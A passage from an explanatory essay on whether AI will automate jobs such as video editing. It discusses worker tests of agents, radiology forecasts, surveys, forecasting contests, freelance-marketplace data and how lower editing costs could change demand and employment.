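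But one person's three tasks are a tiny sample. If two models each have a 50% chance of completing any task, each has a one-in-eight chance of completing all three and the same chance of completing none. Workers also differ in how well they use the tools, as Miessler's criticism of Patel illustrates, and they know they are judging an AI. When staff at Every compared Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, they were split.

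Repeating the test fairly can also be hard. Ho's article was already online, so he had to ask Claude not to look at it, and a later model may have seen it in training. The Platformer reporter tried again after six months but gave the AI a larger role and much more material, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

Workers could fix some of this by choosing unpublished tasks, saving the files and instructions, and giving each new model the same amount of help. A colleague could then judge the results without knowing which model or person produced them. If a hundred video editors each did this with three tasks, they would have more tasks (300) than the entire Remote Labor Index. To test Patel's claim as well, some of them would have to keep using the same agent for six months and compare how many of its edits they accepted in the first and last months.

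## Why knowing a job well or slightly changes how automatable it looks

An editor who tests AI on her own assignments knows what her job involves, so the job looks much safer to her than to someone who has never edited for a living. Most people who predict when AI will replace editors have no such experience. They have seen finished videos, and perhaps someone arranging clips on a timeline, so they may assume that joining clips is the whole job and conclude that an agent that joins clips well can do it. The editor knows that her job also includes working with a director who changes his mind after every screening and using an archive that only she can find her way around.

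The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan asked in a 2025 post, reproduced in Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2*, whether people could divide their own jobs into well-defined tasks, so that automating each task would automate the job. He suspected that most people would say no, but would find the same division plausible for other people's jobs, because they don't know those jobs well enough to see what it misses. He credited Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, with the idea that the parts hardest to automate may lie at the boundaries between tasks, so a list of tasks would leave them out.

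Narayanan claims that people who know less about a job judge it easier to automate, and that they are mistaken. These two claims need separate evidence, because people who know a job well may exaggerate how hard it is to automate.

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AI to make slow progress. When the others asked what it would struggle with, she said she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and training a model for it would be easy.

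They could both have been right. A developer with enough labelled slides could probably train such a model. But Patel points out that the model would have to suit this lab's way of preparing slides, and that the biologist's next small task would need another model. He thinks people are valuable to employers because they pick up such tasks without anyone building a training programme for each one.

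The biologist also argued her case badly by choosing a task that AI is good at. She knew her job well but knew little about AI, and the researcher, who knew AI well, had heard only a sentence or two about her job. The story is based on a single conversation, and Patel tells it to support his view that AI has to learn on the job.

Anson Ho, who tried AI on three of his own tasks, warned in his article for Epoch AI that forecasts based on the claim that "job X is just doing Y" will probably predict automation too early. People describe even neighbouring professions this way. Requarth, in *The Exceptionalism Trap*, describes oncologists who insist that they treat people while radiologists "just analyze images".

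Some outsiders avoid the mistake by assuming that other jobs are as untidy as their own. In *What is automatable and who is replaceable?*, Togelius (2025), a professor who works on AI and games, looks around his subway car and says he wouldn't claim to know what all the compliance analysts and sales executives do all day. He writes that even a new professor has what feels like 10 to 20 jobs, including obscure committees, department politics and complaining students. A student who saw him only in the lecture hall might think lecturing was his whole job.

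### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known prediction of this kind came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only the analysis of images, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

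By 2026 the United States had more radiologists than when he spoke. An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that their number had grown by about 10% in ten years. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives totals of 34,328 for 2010 and 38,306 for 2022. Most of that growth only kept up with the population, since the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites official projections that radiology jobs will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

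The usual explanation is that Hinton mistook one duty, interpreting images, for the whole job. Radiologists also choose how to carry out a scan, supervise it, discuss the findings with other doctors and teach, and some perform procedures on patients. But estimates of how much time they spend interpreting images vary widely. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time on it. A review of published research led by Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, put the share at 66.7%, according to Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* The same review found that radiologists spent 0.2% of their time communicating with patients.

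The two shares measure slightly different things because the larger one includes performing the examinations. The 2012 study may also be out of date. One reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans. If the larger share is closer to the truth, Hinton's picture of how radiologists spend their day was roughly right.

Other duties can't explain the growth in the number of radiologists on either estimate. If AI had taken over all the image work and the number of scans had stayed the same, hospitals would have needed 36% fewer hours from radiologists on the smaller estimate and 67% fewer on the larger. To keep the same number of radiologists busy, scans would have had to increase by 56% (1 / 0.64) or triple (1 / 0.333), assuming that other duties grow in step with scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between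 2018 and early 2025, so AI can't have taken over most of the reading.

One reason is that "reading scans" covers many tasks. Mousa says most models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest share of a day's work. About 60% of models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Narayanan's post described radiology as a field with no identified task at which people beat AI. Given these results, that seems too generous to AI.

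Mammography is an earlier example. In trials during the 1990s, radiologists who used software to help find breast cancer were more accurate than those who worked alone. Researchers then followed 43 clinics, seven of which adopted such software. Doctors at those seven did 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancer. Mousa suggests that doctors defer to software more in daily practice than in experiments. Someone who knew only the trial results would have had no reason to expect this.

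Other obstacles have little to do with how complicated the work is. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Standard malpractice policies often exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own. One investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024.

Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of New York City's public hospitals said he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules allowed it. Replacing them would save him money, and he too may underestimate the work. But if he is even partly right, the number of radiologists depends on regulation as well as the parts of the job Hinton overlooked.

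This makes radiology weak evidence that outsiders misjudge jobs because they don't know them. It is also a poor guide to video editing, where editors need no licence and insurers don't require a human signature. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* similarly objects to treating radiology as a telling case, and disputes the usual account of Hinton's prediction.

The need for radiologists could still fall. Langlotz's team expects AI to reduce the need for radiologists' time by about a third within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%, and thinks growth in scanning will more than make up for this. But if scans keep doubling every ten years, as CT and similar scans nearly did over the past decade, they will increase by about 41% in five years. Two thirds of the time per scan, for 1.41 times as many scans, is about 94% of the present workload. The need for radiologists would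 then fall by about 6% on the central estimate and 28% at the top of the range.

### What the surveys asked

If people underestimate how hard other jobs are to automate, we would expect them to think their own job is safer than work in general. Several surveys appear to show this, but their questions don't match.

*Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) reports a Pew Research Center telephone survey from the summer of 2015. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) report separate Gallup surveys from 2026. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* gives the British and American results of a four-country survey that the polling company YouGov ran in 2025 for Udemy, which sells online courses.

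| Survey | Work in general | Respondent's own job |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2015 | 65% of 2,001 adults thought robots and computers would definitely or probably "do much of the work currently done by humans" within 50 years | 80% of 1,100 workers thought their job would definitely or probably exist "in its current form" in 50 years |
| Gallup, 2026 | 79% of adults thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 18% of 23,717 employees thought AI or automation was very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years |
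| YouGov, UK, 2025 | 70% worried about AI's effect on the economy | 39% worried about its effect on their occupation |
| YouGov, US, 2025 | 72% worried about AI's effect on the economy | 47% worried about losing their job |

The answers in each row can all be correct. Suppose AI eliminates 5% of American jobs in five years and 12% in ten. The 79% who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs would be right, if new jobs didn't make up the loss. Nearly all the workers who expected to keep their own jobs would also be right, though the 18% who expected to lose theirs would be more than the share who did. Pew's answers are also compatible, because machines could do "much" of the work while most occupations survived.

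The YouGov questions allow a fairer comparison, since both ask about worry. But people who worry about the economy may be thinking of prices or their children's prospects. Udemy also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that workers are complacent about their skills.

A better survey would ask a representative sample of workers for the chance that AI will eliminate their own job within ten years, and the chance that it will eliminate the average worker's. If everyone answered accurately, the two averages would be equal, because the average worker's risk is the average of all workers' risks. A gap would show that some answers were wrong, but not whether workers had underestimated the risk to their own jobs or overestimated the risk to everyone else's.

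Even this survey couldn't show that knowledge causes the gap, because workers know their own job better than other jobs but also have much more to lose if it disappears. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure or change how much people know about a particular job, and none of these surveys did.

A smaller study, *Other People's Problems*, comes closer. An abstract for an August 2026 conference, it describes surveys of people in the music industry and of undergraduates. The researchers expected the music workers to rate their own risk of displacement below their colleagues', a pattern they call "comparative AI optimism". They were still collecting data and gave no figures, but said the early results supported their hypothesis. Musicians know a good deal about other musicians' work, so a large gap between the two ratings would be hard to explain by ignorance of that work.

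No published experiment appears to have given people more or less information about an occupation and then asked how soon AI could do it. The closest is an experiment by Menon and Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. The participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated. The dates made little difference to their estimates. But the experiment did not vary how much participants knew about the jobs.

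### Three explanations and their predictions

Psychologists have found an effect that would make unfamiliar jobs look simpler than they are. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how the devices worked, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Someone who feels sure what a video editor does might become less sure after trying to describe an editor's working day.

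The other effect comes from *Support Theory* (1994), in which Tversky and Koehler showed that people judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. For example, people gave a higher total probability to death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause than to death from "natural causes". An outsider considering whether AI might fail at video editing thinks only of failure in general, while an editor can think of many specific failures, such as not hearing a false note in an interview, cutting away too early or misjudging the client, so failure seems more likely to her. This might also help explain why AI researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, since the occupation questions had first made them think about particular jobs.

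Support theory doesn't imply that the longer list gives a better estimate. An editor who lists twelve ways an agent could fail may forget that they overlap. If several happen because the agent can't hear, one improvement to the model could remove them all.

Self-interest could produce the same gap even without a difference in knowledge. People who have spent ten years learning to edit don't want to believe that software will soon do it, and people are often more optimistic about themselves than about others. Requarth thinks that a machine that can do someone's work also threatens their sense of who they are.

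The gap could also reflect real differences between jobs. Plumbers who think their job is safer than office work may be right. Such differences can't explain a gap in the averages of a well-matched national survey, but they could easily explain one within a single occupation.

The explanations predict different things in situations that researchers could arrange or find.

| Explanation | Own job compared with a colleague's identical job | Someone else's job, after a week of watching it | Own former job, after moving to another career |
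|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden detail | Looks about the same | Looks harder to automate than before | Still looks hard to automate |
| Self-interest and optimism | Looks safer | Looks about the same as before | Looks easier to automate than it used to |
| Real differences between jobs | Looks the same | Could look harder or easier, depending on the job | Looks the same unless the job has changed |

The early results from the music industry fit the prediction of optimism, but Gallup's data provide some evidence that workers aren't simply denying the risk. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis matched workers' answers to measures of how much of their occupation's work AI could do, and found that people in more exposed jobs were more likely to fear losing them.

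A reader who commented on Requarth's essay makes a good case that jobs have hidden detail. If specialists in every field say that AI can do other jobs but not theirs, it would be strange to believe them only about the fields they don't know. They may notice the faults in AI's work only in the field they know. Someone who had never edited video might have seen nothing wrong with many of the films that failed only the quality test on Timeline-Bench, although nobody has checked this.

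The three explanations can all be true at once. Hidden detail is a reason for forecasters to give more weight to what workers say about their jobs, while self-interest is a reason to give it less.

### When insiders get it wrong

Requarth's main example of an insider's error is a prediction by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, that when AI does everything else, picking promising startups might be "one of the last remaining fields that people are still doing". Andreessen argued that the work depends on psychology, such as seeing how founders react under pressure and keeping them from falling apart. But his own firm has argued that agents can take over part of video editing, which also depends on reading faces and knowing what will move people.

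Requarth finds similar claims from doctors, accountants, lawyers and screenwriters, who each point to something in their work that they think only a person can supply. Each may be describing a real skill, but AI might learn it, or clients might decide they can do without it. Nor can every profession be among the last to be automated.

Insiders often know too little about AI to judge which parts of their work will be hard for it. People tend to assume that what is difficult for them is difficult for a machine. Ho, however, expected AI to take longer to learn to write an article than to build an interactive website, even though he found writing the article easier. An editor might consider finding one good sentence in four hours of interviews skilled work and hardly count landing a cut on the beat as work, but agents can find the sentence from a transcript and are bad at timing the cut.

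Experience with AI may change workers' minds about whether their jobs are at risk. Makridis reports that people who use AI daily or several times a week are more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year. Some of this difference probably arises because AI can do more of the frequent users' work. Workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing were six to seven percentage points less likely to express this fear, so the answers reflect trust in an employer as well as beliefs about technology. The rise in Gallup's own-job figure from 15% in 2025 to 18% in 2026 (Fortune, 2026) probably reflects both too.

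Knowing a job well is also little help in predicting whether customers will keep paying for it. Udemy writes that newspaper journalists in the 2000s expected the internet to transform their industry but thought that good journalism would protect them personally, though it cites no survey of what they believed. Employment in newspaper newsrooms fell by more than half between 2008 and 2020. AI that could write articles did not cause those losses, so the journalists could have been right about how hard their work was to automate and still have lost their jobs.

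### Who has predicted better?

The record is too thin to favour either side, though on radiology the insiders have done better so far. Langlotz told Knowable Magazine (2026) that he answered Hinton's prediction nearly a decade ago by saying AI would not replace radiologists, but radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. Langlotz also runs a centre for AI in medical imaging, so he knew both the job and the technology. Hinton was closer to the truth about reading images, since AI now matches or beats radiologists on some kinds of scan.

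Outsiders can also expect automation to take longer than it does. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers, most of whom were not mathematicians, expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. It needed about three. Ho, who knows both his own job and AI, also seems to have been too cautious about the website.

These examples are among the few predictions people still remember, and they remember Hinton's partly because it was wrong. A fair comparison would need many forecasts about the same work, made before anyone knew the results.

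Researchers could get them from a benchmark. Suppose they recruit 50 working video editors and 50 AI developers who have never edited for a living, and show all of them the briefs and footage for 60 new assignments. Each forecaster gives the probability that judges in a blind comparison will rate a named agent's video at least as good as a professional's. The agent then does the assignments, and the researchers score the forecasts with the *Brier score*:

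Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the agent succeeds on 15 of the 60 assignments, close to the best result on Timeline-Bench, some typical forecasters would score as follows.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 70% every time, because editing is "just cutting clips" | 0.39 |
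| Says 5% every time, because AI has no taste | 0.23 |
| Says 25% every time | 0.19 |
| Says 60% for the assignments the agent will pass and 15% for the others | 0.06 |

The editor who dismisses the agent scores better here than the overconfident developer, mainly because the agent usually fails. If it had succeeded on 45 of the assignments, the developer would have done better, scoring 0.19 to the editor's 0.68. The forecaster who scores best can tell which assignments suit the agent, and that probably takes knowledge of both editing and AI.

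The same contest could include the missing experiment. Before forecasting, half the developers, chosen at random, would spend a week beside an editor, and half the editors would spend a week using the agent. If the developers who watched an editor gave lower probabilities than the others, that would be good evidence that seeing a job's hidden detail makes it look harder to automate. Their Brier scores would show whether the lower probabilities were also more accurate. To check for self-interest, the researchers could ask the editors to forecast how AI would do on assignments in another trade, such as architectural drawing, and see whether they were more pessimistic about AI in their own.

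A contest over single assignments would favour the developers, because it leaves out the director's changes of mind and everything else that happens between videos. The researchers could also ask the same people to forecast a longer trial, in which 40 companies each replace a staff editor with an agent for six months. The forecasters would predict how many companies choose to keep the agent at the end.

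## Whether test scores match what happens to paid work

In February 2026, Anson Ho pointed out in Epoch AI's newsletter that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with professionals on GDPval, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. He concluded that GDPval was falling short as a leading indicator of automation. Researchers need tests they can run often and grade quickly, so they use clean, self-contained tasks. Ho thinks success on those tasks doesn't carry over to the messier work people do in their jobs.

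GDPval may well have this flaw, but the muted effects were weak evidence of it because GPT-5.2 was only about two months old. A company that wanted to replace staff with it would have needed longer to try it on its own work, change its procedures and decide which staff it no longer needed.

Employers seem to be reacting slowly. ABC Color's *La IA frena la publicación de ofertas de empleo y contratación* (2026) describes a study of job offers posted with the French public employment service. Occupations that AI could most easily automate had 12.4% fewer offers than their pre-ChatGPT trend implied. The researchers think firms are holding back on hiring before they resort to layoffs, partly because they are still working out how to use the technology.

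Other evidence fits Ho's explanation better. In a press release from Upwork (2026), the economist Nick Bloom says that firms everywhere have adopted AI, but most firms in his survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact. However, a firm may count as having adopted AI if its staff draft emails with a chatbot, so the survey isn't conclusive.

Online freelance marketplaces can help show whether employers are slow to adopt AI or benchmarks exaggerate what it can do. Switching to AI is relatively easy there because, as *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) points out, a client who no longer needs anyone doesn't post the job. If employers are merely slow, AI should affect these marketplaces first, but if the benchmarks exaggerate, it should have little effect even there.

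### Five years of contracts on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Each had at least one contract in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and together they completed about 2.26 million contracts. Siddiq and Zhang scored each freelancer's exposure to AI by category of work, using Eloundou and colleagues' estimate of the share of tasks on which a language model alone could halve the time. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, the maximum.

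They then compared how demand changed after ChatGPT in more and less exposed categories:

effect = change in exposed work − change in unexposed work

Demand for Upwork freelancers in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7.0% compared with unexposed ones. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all of Upwork equally, such as a weak economy. In the last four quarters of the study, the relative fall was 9.6%, so the effect was still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

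The average freelancer's exposure was about a third of the maximum, so the same estimate implies a fall of only about 2% for that freelancer. But Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as the logarithm of contracts plus one, because freelancers had no contracts in more than half of the quarters. A 7% fall in contracts plus one means a larger percentage fall in contracts. Someone with two contracts a quarter would lose about 0.21 of a contract, or 10%.

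The sample also leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, who may have lost the most work, and everyone who joined after 2022. If AI let newcomers translate documents cheaply, established translators would lose contracts to them, and the study would show the same fall as if clients had used AI themselves.

Siddiq and Zhang also tested what clients look for. For each quarter, they predicted demand for each freelancer from four sets of information: how the freelancers described themselves, their education and past jobs, their reputation on Upwork, and their posted hourly rate. They fitted the model with all 16 combinations of the four sets and averaged how much each set changed the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the first three sets fell by 7.8% in the most exposed categories compared with unexposed ones, and the contribution of price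 rose by 1.1%. Part of the fall occurred because the four contributions add up to predicted demand, which also fell. The contribution of price rose despite this, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients care more about price because they expect AI to make freelancers' work more alike. If so, AI can reduce a skilled freelancer's income even when it does none of the work on its own. The study is only indirect evidence about video editors, because its exposure scores are for language models and audio and music production is classed as unexposed.

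*Work at the Frontier*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork from November 2026, is more encouraging. It describes larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same subcategory and month, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Clients were therefore mostly buying more work rather than paying more per hour.

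These figures can't measure how much work freelancers lost to AI, because a client who used ChatGPT instead of hiring someone left no posting to count. Both companies also benefit if people believe AI creates freelance work.

### What happened to the small jobs

Reports that AI is eliminating beginners' work on Upwork combine two different claims. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced clients' activity on contracts of $500 and below, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). Vollna, an outside data company, counted a 29.3% fall in entry-level projects in the first half of 2026, from 106,485 to 75,268, according to 虎嗅网.

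Upwork's statement supports Vollna's figure only loosely, because a small contract isn't necessarily for beginners. A client may pay an expert $300 for a morning's work. Vollna also found that projects of all kinds fell by 19.1% over the same period, which is about two thirds of the decline in entry-level projects. That much of the entry-level decline could have happened without any cause specific to beginners.

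AI is one of several causes of the wider fall. In 2026 Upwork cut its revenue forecast for the year from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that management assumed both "a heightened pace of AI-related automation" and no improvement in the labour market. Changes to Google search were also sending Upwork fewer new clients. In mid-2025, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* had described substitution as "real, but limited and transitional".

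Spending fell much less than the number of projects. The value of work on Upwork fell by about 4%, to $966 million, in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that most of the lost projects were small or would never have led to a hire. Spending fell further on Fiverr, a marketplace known for cheap one-off jobs. Its active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, while average spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373. Multiplying the two numbers shows that total spending fell by about 18%, though IT Business Net takes the higher spending per buyer as a sign that the money hasn't vanished.

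The marketplace data partly support both explanations of the muted effects. AI seems to have reduced demand where clients could switch to it easily, so employers' slowness to adopt it probably explains part of the delay elsewhere. But even on Upwork, the estimated losses are far smaller than someone would expect after reading that AI beats professionals on most office tasks.

### More video work, less translation

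Paid video work has held up much better than paid text work. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports an analysis of nearly 125,000 contracts from the year to September 2026 on Useme, a Polish platform that handles freelancers' billing.

| Type of work | Change in number of contracts |
|---|---|
| Video production and editing | Up by more than two thirds |
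| Graphics | +4% |
| Copywriting | −12% |
| Translation | −14% |

Video became the platform's largest category. The category covers podcasts, social media clips and animation as well as conventional editing, so the figures don't show how much of the growth went to people who edit commercials. Nearly one in ten job ads for video work asked for skill in generating pictures or video with AI, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

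Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* similarly states that AI tools for generating images and video have not reduced demand for video editing, image editing or illustration. Upwork also found that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while freelancers' earnings per contract fell by 13%. Their combined earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65), but a freelancer who won the same number of contracts as before would have earned less.

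This roughly matches the benchmark results. The Remote Labor Index left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, while agents do badly on most tests of video editing. Scores may therefore be a better guide to which freelancers lose work first than to how much they lose. Demand for video work could also be growing for reasons unrelated to AI's weaknesses, such as companies wanting more clips for social media. If so, editors might keep getting more work for a while even as agents improve.

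Some clients want evidence that no current benchmark provides. According to 虎嗅网, an online retailer offered $2,000 for AI-made advertising videos in October 2026 and asked applicants for their past advertisements, along with the click rates and sales returns.

### From ten hours to two

AI can put editors out of work without completing a single video. Suppose an editor spends ten hours on each one, and AI tools cut that to two by finding the best lines, assembling a first version and cleaning up the sound. The number of editors needed depends on two things:

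hours of editing needed = videos ordered × hours per video

| Videos ordered | Hours per video | Total hours | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | Starting point |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | −80% |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | −60% |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | None |
| 700 | 2 | 1,400 | +40% |

Suppose an AI tool lets one video editor do the work of five. Four out of five editors would lose their jobs if clients ordered the same number of videos, but none would if clients ordered five times as many. The tool would score 0% on a benchmark that requires finished work, because a person still has to complete every video.

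Clients are more likely to order five times as many videos if editing makes up most of the cost. If editing were the whole cost, the price could fall by 80%, and five times as many videos would cost clients no more than before. But if filming, music and everything else made up half the cost, the price would fall by only 40%, and five times as many videos would cost clients three times as much as before (5 × 0.6 = 3).

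Visual effects are a common example of demand growing fast enough to sustain employment. Software has made individual effects much cheaper in recent decades, but film-makers used the savings to put many more into each film, and audiences came to expect better ones, so employment of effects artists grew. That growth depended on studios continuing to commission films and series. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023 reduced production, effects companies had too little work, and in February 2025 the Technicolor group, which owned the effects studio MPC, collapsed.

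OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also points out that lower costs may raise demand enough for employment to grow. Jobs may also survive because customers want to deal with a person or because institutions need someone to hold accountable. Those reasons protect a staff editor who works closely with a director more than they protect a freelancer whose clients only see the file.

The official projection is that US editors' employment will grow by 3% to 4% from 2024 to 2034, or about 1,300 to 1,700 jobs. By the calculation above, demand for edited video would have to rise by about 30% to produce that growth if AI cut the hours per video by 20% over the decade, and slightly more than fivefold if it cut them by 80%. The projection starts from 2024, before agents could edit even short films reliably, so it is weak evidence about their effect.

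### More code than software

Doing one part of a job faster doesn't necessarily produce more finished work. Programming provides the best evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

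At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so the coding behind each release more than doubled. Some of the extra code may have improved the software, some may have been more verbose, and some may never have reached users because people still had to decide what to build, review the code and approve its release.

The same could happen in video. An agent might let an editor make six versions of a commercial in the time one used to take. If the client then spends a week choosing among them, the company may publish hardly any more commercials. Someone who assumed that six times as many versions meant six times as many commercials would badly overestimate the effect on output, and probably on employment too.

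### When the worse video is the better buy

Benchmarks can also understate how much AI replaces human workers, because clients compare what each version is worth to them with what it costs, and don't always buy the best one. For example, if a freelance editor charges $500 for a commercial and an agent costs $10, the editor is the better choice only if the editor's version is worth over $490 more to the client.

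| Client | Value of the editor's version | Value left after paying $500 | Value of the AI's version | Value left after paying $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | $700 | $200 | $350 | $340 |
| National chain | $20,000 | $19,500 | $12,000 | $11,990 |

Both clients think the editor's version is much better, so the agent would lose both blind comparisons. The chain hires the editor, but the shop uses the agent, even though it thinks the result is only half as good. The shop would change its mind if checking and correcting the agent's version took more than $140 worth of its time.

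The price gap can be much larger than this. Finance.ua's *Чи здатний штучний інтелект замінити фрілансерів*, which summarises a Washington Post article, describes a game from the Remote Labor Index that a person made for $1,485 and Claude Sonnet made for less than $30. The AI's game was playable but lacked the brewing theme the client had asked for. It would be of little use to a brewery, though someone who just wanted a simple game on their website might have been happy to accept it and save over $1,455.

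This would explain why Upwork noticed the effect of AI first on contracts of $500 or less. Clients have less to lose from a mediocre result on those jobs, even if AI is no better at them than at larger ones. An editor who makes cheap videos for small firms may lose work while agents still fail most of the benchmark's projects.

Some clients find that AI's cheaper work isn't good enough and pay a person to fix it. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report on the growth of such work and adds that freelancers complain of low offers. According to 虎嗅网, Upwork found that listings for fixing or finishing AI's work had grown by 70% in a year, and that those in design had reached 7.9 times their 2023 level. A client who once paid an illustrator for a whole children's book might now generate the pictures and pay someone only to make the characters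 consistent, so the freelancer still gets a commission, but it may be much smaller.

### Adding up lost wages

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched a website that expresses job losses in dollars. According to CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026), the site combines the number of job cuts that companies attribute to AI with the average salary of the workers affected, and estimates the impact per person in each US state.

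At its simplest, the calculation is:

wages lost per year = job cuts attributed to AI × average salary

CAIS cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. If those workers had each earned $90,000, the low end of CAIS's range for a software engineer, the lost pay would total $9 billion a year.

That figure assumes that nobody finds another job. If each worker were unemployed for six months and then earned 90% of their old salary, the first-year loss would be 55% as large, or about $5 billion. CAIS acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and the jobs that AI creates.

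The number of job cuts is uncertain too. A company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is replacing staff with AI, which would make the total too high. Other companies may replace people with AI without saying so. CAIS says the count includes only companies that attribute layoffs to AI in regulatory filings, so it probably misses many small employers.

The dashboard counts job cuts, so it also misses the kinds of substitution that seem to come first. When a French company leaves a vacancy unfilled, or a shop makes its own commercial with an agent, nobody is laid off. CAIS presents the dashboard alongside the Remote Labor Index, but the dashboard doesn't count freelancers who stop getting commissions.
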